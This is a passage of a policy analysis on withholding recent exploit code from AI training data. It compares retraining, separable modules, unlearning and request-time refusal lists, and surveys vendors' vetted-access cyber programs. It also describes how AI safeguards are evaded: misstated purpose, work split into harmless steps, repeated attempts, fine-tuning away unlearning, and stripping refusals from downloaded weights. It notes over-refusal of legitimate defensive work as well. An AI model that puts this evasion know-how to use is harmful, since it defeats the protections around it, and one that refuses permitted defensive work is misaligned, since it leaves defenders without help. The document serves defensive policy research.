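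The filter is therefore most likely to help with models small enough for a home computer, but those models are improving too. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on consumer graphics cards caught up with the best models within a year or less. If that also holds for exploit writing, a home computer could run a model that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. Epoch AI measured general ability, so exploit writing might take longer.

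Filtering may also make little difference to small models, because they generally retain less of their training data than large ones and a recent exploit may appear in only a handful of documents. The filter would limit models most if they are large enough to memorize a recent exploit but not skilled enough to write one. That group is shrinking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the security tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

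An unskilled attacker does not necessarily rely on the model recalling exploit code, either. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes one who gave Claude vague instructions and let it look for exposed services, identify possible flaws and write the exploit code. The article argues that an open-weight model such as Qwen 3.6, running on the attacker's own computer, could now do the same.

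Anyone who attacks machines over the internet can also download an exploit and give it to an offline model. The filter would be hardest to get around for malicious software that carried a small model into an isolated network, where neither the model nor the attacker could look anything up. Even there, the attacker could package a collection of exploits with the model.

### Would the model also lose general skill?

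Withholding recent exploits could also make a model worse at attacking flaws it has never read about, if those exploits teach it how to write exploits in general. A large loss is unlikely, because a 99-day window would withhold about 3,900 different exploits at a time, by the earlier estimate. Exploit-DB alone holds about 12 times as many, and nearly all of them would stay in the training data.

However, counting all exploits equally may understate the value of recent ones. Much of Exploit-DB dates from 2006–2010, and software makers have added many protections since then. Recent exploits are more likely to show how attackers get around current protections, so losing one could matter more than losing an old one. The filter would still let in exploits from the past few years for flaws that most owners had patched, which limits this effect.

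Practice can also build the skill without new text. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 uses the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to later training, mainly reinforcement learning in artificial environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included security tasks. GLM-5.3 then scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore become much better at security tasks with no new exploits in its pretraining data. This doesn't show that practice can replace older exploits, because the underlying model had presumably read many of them.

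When Moonshot removed security material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's performance on recent flaws fell by less than ten percentage points. Filtering only recent exploits out of the original pretraining data could have a larger or smaller effect.

Filtering is most likely to accidentally weaken abilities close to the withheld subject. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict weapons filter mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology. For exploit code, the equivalent abilities would be debugging and fixing insecure programs. But exploits still inside their withholding windows make up only about one document in a million, so a reasonably accurate filter should leave those abilities almost unchanged.

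### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would compare three versions of one model. The first would be trained on all the exploit code, and the second would be trained without exploits for widely unpatched flaws. The third would be trained without an equal number of randomly chosen older exploits, to show whether recent ones matter more. The model would have to be large enough to write exploits, because a test on a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* would probably measure only recall.

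Researchers would then test all three on the same flaws without web access. They would count an exploit as successful only if it worked on the vulnerable version of the software and failed on the patched one, as Xiao and colleagues did. Testing on different sets of flaws would separate the possible effects.

| Test | What a lower score for the filtered model would mean |
|---|---|
| Withheld flaws, with only the CVE identifier and the software | It can no longer recall the exploits |
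| Withheld flaws, with the patch and advisory | Recall helps even when the model could write its own exploit |
| Flaws disclosed after the snapshot, with the patch and advisory | It has lost general skill |
| Withheld flaws, with the published exploit in the prompt | It is worse at using code that someone gives it |

The test would need many more flaws than earlier studies used. If each version of the model were tested on a different group of flaws, each group would need about 1,000 flaws to give an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference like the one in *Patch-to-PoC*. Some flaws are much harder than others, so testing every version on the same flaws would remove differences in difficulty between groups and reduce the number needed.

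A cheaper study could compare existing models with different cutoffs, such as Claude Fable 5 (January 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (June 2026). Exploits published between March and May could be in the newer model's data but not in the older one's, while exploits for flaws disclosed since July should be in neither. Suppose the newer model did 12 points better on the spring flaws and 8 points better on the later ones. The 8 points would reflect its greater skill, and the remaining 4 would be a rough estimate of the gain from training on text about the spring flaws. Some of that gain would come from advisories and news reports, so removing only the exploit code would probably lower the model's score by less than 4 points.

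## What do defenders lose when exploit code is withheld?

Defenders probably lose little when exploit code is withheld. They use it to test and protect systems, and they need it most while many systems are unpatched, which is when the rule keeps it out of training data. But a model's training data is already months old when the model comes out, so someone dealing with a new flaw has to give the model current material whether or not the developer filtered anything. Defenders can also still download the code from the web. Withholding it matters most to people who test slowly patched equipment, such as routers, with a model that can't search the web.

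### What defenders do with exploit code

A company with a thousand servers may not know which ones a new flaw affects, because version numbers can mislead and some flaws can be exploited only with certain settings. The company can test each server by running a harmless version of the exploit against it. If the exploit succeeds, the server is vulnerable, and if it fails once the company has installed the patch, the patch has probably worked.

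Security staff also use exploit code to write detection rules, which monitoring software uses to recognize attacks in network traffic or system logs. They run the exploit on a test machine, record the traces it leaves, and write a rule that matches those traces but not ordinary activity. A good rule gives some protection to machines that nobody can patch yet.

Exploit code can also give organizations the incentive they need to install patches, as Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argues in CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*.

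Google Project Zero, a team that looks for undisclosed flaws in widely used software, decided to delay its own publications. Writing for the team, Willis (2021) conceded that the delay would make it harder for defenders to assess risks, decide what to patch first, test patches, find similar flaws, set up temporary protections and write detection rules.

Defenders do most of this work early. In the latest Qualys data, about 86% of the fixes that companies made in the year after a KEV listing came in the first 99 days, which is how long the window lasts at θ = 0.2. If each fix needs one test, about six in seven tests happen while the rule is withholding the code. Defenders need detection rules even sooner, because attacks on a flaw like React2Shell begin within hours.

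### GitHub and the ProxyLogon exploit

In March 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email server. The dispute that followed covered most of the arguments for and against withholding exploit code from defenders.

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting four zero-day flaws in Exchange that researchers named ProxyLogon. Microsoft released emergency patches, and more groups began attacking. A week later an estimated 125,000 servers were still unpatched, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021), a repost of an Ars Technica article. On March 10 Nguyen Jang, a researcher in Vietnam, posted exploit code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. GitHub took it down after six hours, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting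 policy in light of recent scandal* (2021).

A GitHub spokesperson said in VICE's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* that the company recognized the educational and research value of exploit code, but removed this code because it targeted a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were actively exploiting. The Record attributes the removal to Microsoft's security team, but Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, doubted that Microsoft had played any part.

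Jang said he had wanted to warn owners and give them a last chance to patch, and he accepted the removal. His code didn't run as posted because he had left it full of errors "for trolling the reader" (Malwarebytes, 2021), but three researchers found that it worked after some adjustments. The errors would have stopped only people who couldn't fix them, and today a language model could probably fix the code for those people.

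Dave Kennedy, founder of the security company TrustedSec, was shocked that Microsoft's GitHub had removed exploit code for a Microsoft product after a patch was out. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero regretted that researchers can't share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits of sharing outweighed the risks. Tenable argues in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept defenders from studying the code while attackers passed it around on underground forums.

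Hutchins replied to Kennedy that more than 50,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched, and he called the release of a complete exploit reckless. He also pointed out that GitHub had previously removed exploits for other companies' products. Some analysts noted that small organizations couldn't patch quickly, however strong the incentive. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary suggested that researchers keep their exploits private and publish defensive measures based on them.

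Kennedy and Hutchins were partly talking about different things, since Kennedy meant that a patch existed and Hutchins meant that many owners hadn't installed it. The timed rule follows Hutchins because it depends on the share of systems still unpatched. It also resembles Graeber's suggestion because it leaves advisories and detection rules in the training data.

The removal probably had little effect, because copies remained on other sites and GitHub later let Jang and others upload the code again. Attackers could still get it, as the critics said, but so could defenders, which weakens Tenable's complaint that defenders lost access.

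### The policy GitHub adopted

GitHub proposed clearer rules on exploits and malware in April 2021. Hanley's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) invited comments until June 1 and distinguished actively harmful content from stored code that supports research. Some researchers feared that GitHub would start policing legitimate work. The final rules, in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), explicitly permit security research that attackers could also use. They explain when GitHub may step in to disrupt an attack, let users appeal, and suggest that projects list a contact so that people can settle complaints without involving GitHub.

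GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* now allows restrictions only in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", when attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver exploits or malware. In those cases, GitHub usually requires a login to see the content and removes it only as a last resort. "Restrictions are temporary where feasible", and GitHub doesn't try to purge every copy. Under this policy, the number of unpatched servers wouldn't by itself justify removing code like Jang's.

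A login requirement could also keep exploit code out of AI training data, because web crawlers generally collect only pages that are open to everyone. A crawl made during a restriction would probably miss the code, and a snapshot based on that crawl would still lack it after GitHub lifted the restriction.

GitHub went further in 2026 and banned an account that had posted exploits for Windows zero-days. devtake (2026) considers the ban easier to defend than the 2021 removal because the Windows flaws had no patch, though it wrongly states that attackers weren't exploiting ProxyLogon. According to *surviving GITHUB, MICROSOFT, and ANATEL repression without a cent (1/2)*, a partisan post on a hacking forum, GitHub imposed the ban at the end of May, and GitLab, another code-hosting site, then banned the researcher too.

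### Project Zero's extra 30 days

Project Zero follows the customary 90-day disclosure policy. In 2020 it published the details on day 90 even if the patch had come out much earlier. The team hoped that vendors would patch sooner to give users more time to update, but Willis reports no significant change in how fast they patched. Vendors also kept objecting that exploits came out before most users had the patch.

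In 2021 Google Project Zero added 30 days to its disclosure schedule to give users time to update. Under its current *90+30 policy*, a software maker has 90 days to release a patch, and the details of the flaw come out 30 days after the patch. If the maker releases a patch on day 47, for example, the details come out on day 77. The maker has only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, but users still get 30 days after the patch. Tim Willis of Project Zero had expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they are still 90 and 30.

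If a software maker misses Project Zero's deadline for a patch without arranging a short extension, Project Zero publishes the details of the vulnerability even though users can't patch it yet. The threat of publication gives makers a reason to hurry. The timed filter instead withholds exploit code for as long as there is no patch, and leaving that code out of a language model is unlikely to make any company work faster.

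Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced each flaw's existence within about a week of reporting it to the maker. The early notice is meant to help fixes reach users sooner, since a chip maker's fix, for example, reaches them only after phone makers add it to their own updates (Willis, 2025). The announcement names the maker and product but includes no technical details or exploit code.

There is little evidence so far on whether the notices help. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026), updated on November 3, lists 57 fixed flaws, with a median of 42 days from report to fix. For 46 of them, the date the fix first reached a user's device is unknown.

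### Chrome's 14 weeks

At first, only the person who reports a flaw in Chrome and selected others can read the report, according to *Life of a Security Issue* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google (2026) says in its August release announcement that details may stay restricted "until a majority of users are updated with a fix". In practice, reports become public about 14 weeks after the fix enters Chromium's public code. The *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that many flaws also affect other products, whose users need time to get the fix.

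Companies that build products on Chromium can apply to see reports earlier, but makers of antivirus and intrusion-detection software can't. The Chromium project reasons that people who always install the latest version don't need to assess individual flaws. This reasoning holds for a browser that updates itself, but not for a router whose owner has to wait for scheduled maintenance to update it.

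The restriction doesn't hide the fix. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) acknowledges that attackers can study a fix in the public code during the weeks it typically takes to reach most users, so it is hard to tell how many attacks the 14-week delay prevents. Google is also trying to deliver fixes faster. Chrome moved to a two-week release cycle on September 8 (Mason and Ravichandran, *Fresher features, faster fixes*, 2026), and Google is testing two security updates a week.

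The table compares these delays with the timed filter. The last column uses the 2024–25 Qualys curve, which covers companies' machines rather than these products.

| Practice | What is withheld | When it ends | Share still unpatched by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Technical details and exploits | 30 days after the patch | 35% |
| Chrome | Reports of flaws | About 14 weeks after the fix enters the code | 20% |
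| Timed filter, θ = 0.2 | Exploit code in training data | First snapshot after day 99 | 20% or less |

Chrome's delay happens to be almost the same length as the filter's window. But Chrome's users usually update much faster than the curve suggests, so after 14 weeks far fewer of them should still be vulnerable.

On May 20, 2026, an automated system published the report of a Chrome flaw that Google hadn't fixed for users. The system had marked the flaw as fixed on February 12, according to This Is Game SEA, a gaming news site. Android Authority's *Your browser could already be part of a botnet* (2026) reports that exploit code was public the next day, with no confirmed fix available. A training filter that relied on the same record could have let the code into a training data snapshot at the end of May, when every user was still vulnerable. The AI developer should therefore check that a patch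 has reached users before starting the waiting period for exploit code.

### Why a model is harder to correct than a web page

GitHub can restore a page in a minute and Project Zero can publish on a set day, but with the filter, users have to wait for a later model, which by the earlier estimate would typically come four to nine months after the window closes. Mistakes also last longer, because a developer can't simply delete an exploit from a trained model. Google can at least hide a report again, although copies may remain elsewhere.

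However, defenders lose much less when a page is filtered from training data than when it is removed. When GitHub removed Jang's code, people had to look for it elsewhere. The filter leaves the page online, so defenders, like attackers, can still paste the code into a prompt.

### How security teams use AI for this work

Recent security tools generally give a model current information instead of relying on what it learned in training. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and Montiel, 2026) describes a system at Amazon Web Services that writes rules for detecting malicious web requests. Amazon built the system because people couldn't write rules by hand for the more than 48,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025. For each flaw, the system gives the model a Nuclei template, a structured file that describes the flaw for a scanner. Because the model is given this template, the system can work on flaws disclosed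 after the model was trained.

*GRIDAI* (2025) gives a model recorded attack traffic and an example detection rule, then asks which vulnerabilities the traffic exploits. A model trained on the exploit code might identify them more easily, so filtering that code out could make such a tool somewhat worse. The training data would still include advisories about any flaw disclosed before the data snapshot.

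For other tools, the main difficulty is writing the rule correctly. *RulePilot* (2025) presents an agent that writes rules for the software that companies use to collect and search their security logs, and emphasizes the specialized knowledge these rules require. The timed filter leaves that knowledge in the training data.

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) tests Sublime Security's agent for writing rules that catch malicious emails. The researchers remove one expert-written rule from the agent's reference material, give the agent an email that the rule would catch, and compare the rule it writes with the expert's. A similar test could show how well a model writes rules to detect a withheld exploit when it has only a sample of the attack.

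Google's Chrome team also built a knowledge base of all previously identified Chrome CVEs and the full history of changes to the code, partly to give its models information beyond their training data. The models run on machines without general internet access, which shows that defenders can provide reference material offline. A separate system checks incoming reports for a proof of concept and tests reproducible flaws on the affected versions of Chrome. This work relies on the code in the report rather than code from the model's training data.

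These examples show how developers design such tools, but not how many security teams use them. Research interest is broad, though. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) finds that vulnerability repair, intrusion detection and incident response each account for more than a tenth of the papers it surveys.

### How much defensive work involves withheld code?

The filter would rarely affect a company's patching, according to a rough calculation. The calculation uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of unpatched systems, including θ = 0.2, but counts the fixes companies make on a model's release day. It covers only flaws patched in the past year.

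| Time from snapshot to release | Flaws newer than the snapshot | Flaws with withheld code | Flaws with code left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 77% | 16% | 8% |
| 126 days | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| 182 days | 94% | 5% | 1% |

With a six-month lag, 94% of the fixes involve flaws that would be missing from that training snapshot even without the filter. The filter affects only 5% of the fixes. Even with the shortest lag in the table, the share it affects falls from 16% on release day to about 2% six months later.

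For routers, however, nearly half of the fixes on release day would involve withheld code, even with a six-month lag, if the unpatched share of Cisco IOS XE systems halves every 232 days. The filter would therefore hinder defenders most on the same equipment where it protects the most machines.

A model that lacks an exploit can often write a new one, but it may need information that defenders don't have. For example, GLM-5.3's high score on known vulnerabilities comes from a benchmark that supplies the software's source code, according to *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026). A company testing a commercial router usually doesn't have the router's source code.

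A faulty exploit is also more dangerous for a defender than for an attacker. An attacker whose exploit fails can try again, but a defender may conclude that a vulnerable machine is safe. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) warns that AI agents are prone to writing incorrect proofs of concept. Defenders should first check that an exploit works on a copy of the system that they know is vulnerable, and a published exploit that others have already tested saves them some of that work. Someone testing an isolated network can bring an archive of such exploits along with the model.

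## Can the window be opened and closed without retraining?

The developer of a hosted model can open and close the window without retraining by keeping a list of widely unpatched vulnerabilities outside the model and declining requests for exploits against them. The list can be changed within hours. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can publish withheld material later as an optional add-on, but cannot take anything back. Some methods can switch off part of what a model has learned, but researchers have tried them only on fairly small models, and apparently never on exploit code.

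The restriction has to start at disclosure and end once enough owners have patched, which can take from days to more than a year. A method is therefore useful if the developer can change it quickly, it can target a single vulnerability, and it still works on downloaded copies.

Starting a restriction on a finished model is different from ending one. If a flaw was disclosed after the training data was collected, there is probably no exploit code to remove. A developer would need to add a restriction later if the filter had missed some code or used a wrong patch date, as could have happened with the Chrome flaw in May 2026. The developer would also need one if the model could write the exploit itself, but changing the training data would not help much in that case.

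### Adding the code back through later training

Every few months, the developer could take the logged documents whose windows had closed and train the existing model on them.

Training on the documents as they leave the window would take little compute. By the earlier estimate, a 99-day window holds about 25,000 documents at any time, so roughly that many leave every 99 days. At 2,000 tokens each (an invented figure), they total 50 million tokens, compared with the trillions in a full pretraining run.

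The greater risk is that new training overwrites old knowledge. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) continued training a general 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens from a single subject. Training on code alone raised its average score on coding tests from 1.1 to 21.0, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 55.9 to 29.5, close to the 25 or so expected from guessing. The damage depended on the training material, and a version trained on Reddit posts still scored 56.1 on MMLU.

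An update with exploit code would use about a thousandth as much text, and the developer could mix in ordinary text to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text, then added specialist subjects with about 40 million tokens for each. The results on both the added subject and general text were close to those of models that had the subject in their data from the start.

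That is encouraging, because the amount of text is similar to the estimate for exploits. But 40 million tokens on one subject repeat the same ideas many times, while a particular exploit may appear in only a few documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that models may learn less from material added after pretraining. The developer would have to check that the model had learned the exploits and hadn't forgotten anything else.

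Post-training makes it harder to add exploit code after systems are patched. If the developer trains the finished assistant on raw exploit code, the assistant may become worse at following instructions or more willing to help attackers. Training the underlying pretrained model on the code avoids this, but the developer then has to repeat the post-training and safety tests, so an update that takes days to train could take weeks to reach users.

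Later training can also work for downloaded models. With a technique called LoRA, the developer leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which it can publish as a separate file. Defenders who want the newly allowed exploits can install the file. But an attacker can make a similar file as soon as exploit code is public, so the developer controls only the official version.

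### Parts that a developer can switch off

Another approach is to train on the exploit code from the beginning but confine what the model learns from it to particular parameters. The developer switches those parameters off while the window is open and back on when it closes, without further training.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a general way to do this. Training calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of those changes depending on the document, so that chosen material mostly affects chosen parameters.

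Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Training handles three groups of documents differently:

- Documents labeled as restricted can change only the reserved parameters.
- Some documents labeled as harmless pass through the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so that it learns to work without them.
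- The remaining documents, including any that the classifier is unsure about, can change everything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Shilov and colleagues removed biology this way from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data, but reaching the same general ability took about 5% more computing.

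The method also works when some labels are missing, which is important when most exploit reports have no CVE identifier. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabeled. Afterward, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Once the reserved parameters have learned some Spanish from the labeled text, similar unlabeled text mostly changes those parameters too.

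Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects with a method they call GRAM. They added a small module to each layer of the model for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Any combination of modules can be on or off, so one training run can replace several runs on differently filtered data. With half of the labels missing, the model predicted text on the switched-off subjects only about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. With filtering, the model did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, so filtering removed much less.

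Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between what the models kept and what they lost generally widened with size. The cybersecurity module comes closest to exploit code, but its text was research papers on operating systems, networks, security and cryptography. The researchers also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a restricted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, as writing exploits does with programming.

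In *FlexOlmo*, each data owner trains an additional part of the model, called an expert, on its own data while the shared part stays fixed. Anyone running the combined model can leave out an expert. When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. The code expert learned from general software repositories, not from a collection of exploits.

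Shi and colleagues also measured how often a model could reproduce its training documents. They gave it the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and had it continue each one ten times. The combined model closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on the mathematics data. If exploit code behaves similarly, the model may be able to reproduce little of it exactly even before access is switched off, although widely copied exploits are probably easier to memorize.

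### Could a developer switch off one vulnerability?

A separate GRAM module for each vulnerability would be impractical. A developer could instead group exploits by product type and by the quarter in which the patch came out. Three product types over four quarters would need 12 modules, which is plausible because Roland and colleagues separated up to 20 categories of children's stories. But each of their modules for real subjects had a tenth as many neurons as the main block in its layer. Twelve modules of that size would more than double the number of neurons in each layer, although modules for exploit code could probably be smaller.

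Grouping also makes the window less precise. If one brand of router is still widely unpatched after the others have mostly been patched, the developer has to withhold the whole group or restore all of it.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) achieved much finer control in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and made each article separately removable. In each layer, every article used the same 500 shared neurons plus its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Facts that appeared in only one article were mostly stored in that article's 100 neurons, while facts that appeared in many were stored in the shared neurons.

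When the researchers switched off an article's selection, the model lost facts found only in that article but kept facts that other articles also contained. The model then closely matched one retrained without the article. The researchers also removed the Harry Potter books from another model, and further training on part of the books restored the knowledge no faster than it taught a model never trained on them.

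For the filter, the developer could assign each vulnerability its own set of neurons. Every copy of an exploit would need the same label. Otherwise, the code would appear to come from many independent sources, and the model would probably learn it in the shared neurons, which the switch doesn't affect. Ghosal and colleagues also note that the developer must choose the sources before training, and that they haven't solved how to handle removal requests that don't match those sources. An exploit the filter missed would therefore have no switch of its own.

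Whoever runs a downloaded copy of the model decides which neurons to use, so the developer would have to delete the selections before release, and the selections overlap. With the settings in the Wikipedia experiment, deleting the selections for 100 vulnerabilities would on average remove 72% of the pool (1 − (1 − 100/8,000)¹⁰⁰). Deleting them for the 3,900 exploits inside a 99-day window would remove practically all of it, including what the model had learned from harmless documents. A separate pool for recent exploits would avoid that damage.

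GRAM and *FlexOlmo* are easier to use with open-weight models, because the developer can leave a whole module out of the release and publish it after the windows close. Once the module is published, though, a mistake would be permanent.

### Unlearning and suppression

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. In principle, a developer could use it when exploit code gets into the training data by mistake.

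Current methods for removing knowledge from a trained model are neither precise nor durable. When Ghosal and colleagues used two common methods to remove single Wikipedia articles, the model lost facts from related articles about as quickly as facts from the target. Removing exploit code could likewise remove knowledge of the advisory and how to fix the flaw. Shilov and colleagues reversed another common method, RMU, with 50 steps of further training on biology. Undoing selective gradient masking or a strict data filter took 350 steps. Durability matters less for a hosted model if customers can't train it themselves, but the model could still lose related knowledge.

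In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi try to prevent the learning instead. They first filter the data. Then, after every 50 ordinary steps throughout pretraining, they add one that trains the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They use medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and train models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

The researchers then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to undo each defense. They fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a medical database, until it predicted other PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did.

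| Defense, at about 1 billion parameters | Medical tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

Suppression was more effective in larger models. It was about 3 times as resistant as filtering at 113 million parameters and 20 times as resistant at 1 billion. The model lost little general ability, but it also became worse at biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep.

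In absolute terms, the protection is still weak. At 2,000 tokens per document, 2.09 million tokens is about 1,000 documents, and Exploit-DB alone has far more exploits. The results also come from a single broad subject, and Glarou and Jaggi do not claim that the results extend to hazardous abilities or to larger models.

For a timed window, this kind of resistance is partly a disadvantage. A developer who wants to let exploit code back in has to train the model on the missing material, just as an attacker would. If suppression makes that training take 20 times as long for the attacker, it probably does the same for the developer. The developer can pay for the extra computing, but may have only a few short documents about each exploit and would have to train on each one many times.

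The developer could finish two versions of the model, one with suppression and one without. At 521 million parameters, suppression was slightly more resistant when it started 60% of the way through pretraining. Splitting the training at that point would require about 40% more pretraining compute, not counting the suppression steps. For material that should stay out permanently, such as weapons data, the developer would never need to reverse the suppression. Separable modules suit exploit code better because the developer can switch them back on without retraining.

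### A list at the point of use

For a hosted model, the developer can apply the window to requests instead of training data. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 article from the AI security company Irregular, suggests that a reasonable policy might refuse to write exploits for flaws that have only just become public, but allow them for older flaws that most owners should have patched.

The developer could run such a policy as follows:

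1. When a vulnerability becomes public, add its CVE identifier, the product and the affected versions to a list.
2. Use a classifier to detect requests to write or run an exploit, including steps that an AI agent takes on its own.
3. Compare the target with the list. If it matches, decline the request unless the user has approval for this kind of work.
4. Update each unpatched share as new scans or patching data arrive, and take the vulnerability off the list when the share falls to θ.

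The first step takes hours at most, and none of the steps changes the model. The developer also avoids the release lag, because a hosted model from last year can use today's list.

A list also covers exploits the model could work out without recalling them from training. In the earlier invented example, filtering lowered the success rate of a strong model without web access from 60% to 50%. If safeguards stopped nine in ten attempts to get help, however the model would have produced the exploit, success would fall from 60% to 6%. But an attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of getting past the safeguards, would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also has to notice repeated attempts and restrict the account.

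### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

Both companies already restrict exploit work and relax the limits for people they have vetted. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February 2026. By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Ordinary users got the standard safeguards, verified defenders got fewer refusals, and a smaller group got a more permissive model for authorized attacks on test systems.

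In OpenAI's example, the standard model declines to write an exploit for React2Shell, while the version for verified defenders writes one. The React patch was 155 days old by then, and on the pooled Qualys curve only about 16% of systems would still have been vulnerable, so a timed rule with θ = 0.2 would have allowed the request from anyone. OpenAI's limits here depend on the user and the task, and the company doesn't mention patching as a condition.

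In August OpenAI expanded a related program, Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often each responded to requests for advanced security work:

| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
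| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference on these requests, presumably because OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse them. A developer can edit a list kept outside the model in minutes, but taking a vulnerability off that list won't help a defender if the model itself still refuses. The developer would need either a model trained to follow the list or a permissive model with strict controls around it.

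According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company has since trained GPT-6 Astra so that OpenAI can make the model itself refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. A similar setting might work for recently disclosed vulnerabilities, though OpenAI doesn't describe one.

The safeguards are improving, but they still miss some prohibited requests and disrupt some legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work at launch, including some that isn't obviously about security.

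An earlier Anthropic help page likewise divides the activity blocked on its Opus and Sonnet models into two groups. The first is almost purely malicious work, such as writing ransomware, and security professionals can't get that block adjusted through the company's application process. The second is work with legitimate uses, including exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic blocks this by default, but approved users can get access.

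Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, now has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks on test systems, exploit development | Organizations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
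| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure | Organizations, up to 25 users | None set |

These review times are too long for someone who applies after a flaw like React2Shell becomes public, because attacks on React2Shell began within hours. Security teams therefore need approval in advance. Independent researchers can get only the Defense tier, which doesn't list exploit development. Anthropic also generally requires participants to let it retain their data, and warns that its safeguards may still block approved work.

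Because both companies already restrict exploit requests from ordinary users, a list tied to patching would mostly loosen their rules. People without approval could get help testing old flaws, while only vetted defenders could get help with recent ones. That would help small organizations that can't easily complete an application. It would also help attackers find the last unpatched machines, so for products such as routers, the developer would need to keep the restriction until only a small share remained unpatched.

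Matching requests to the list would be imperfect. Users don't always name the vulnerability, and Irregular notes that they can misstate their purpose or divide the work into harmless-looking steps. Someone who is refused can also use another developer's model. None of these controls works once users can download the weights, because they can leave out the list and train the model to stop refusing.

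### How the methods compare

| Method | How fast it can change | How precise it is | Does it work on downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and retraining | Months | One document | Yes, until someone adds the code back |
| Later training on withheld code | Days to weeks, and only to end a restriction | One document, though learning may be uneven | As an optional update |
| Separable modules | Minutes, once built into the model | A group of exploits | Yes, if the developer leaves the module out |
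| Separate neurons for each source | Minutes, once built into the model | Potentially one vulnerability | Only if the developer deletes the neurons, which can damage other knowledge |
| Unlearning after training | Probably hours to days, plus testing | Poor, with damage to related knowledge | Barely, since a little training reverses it |
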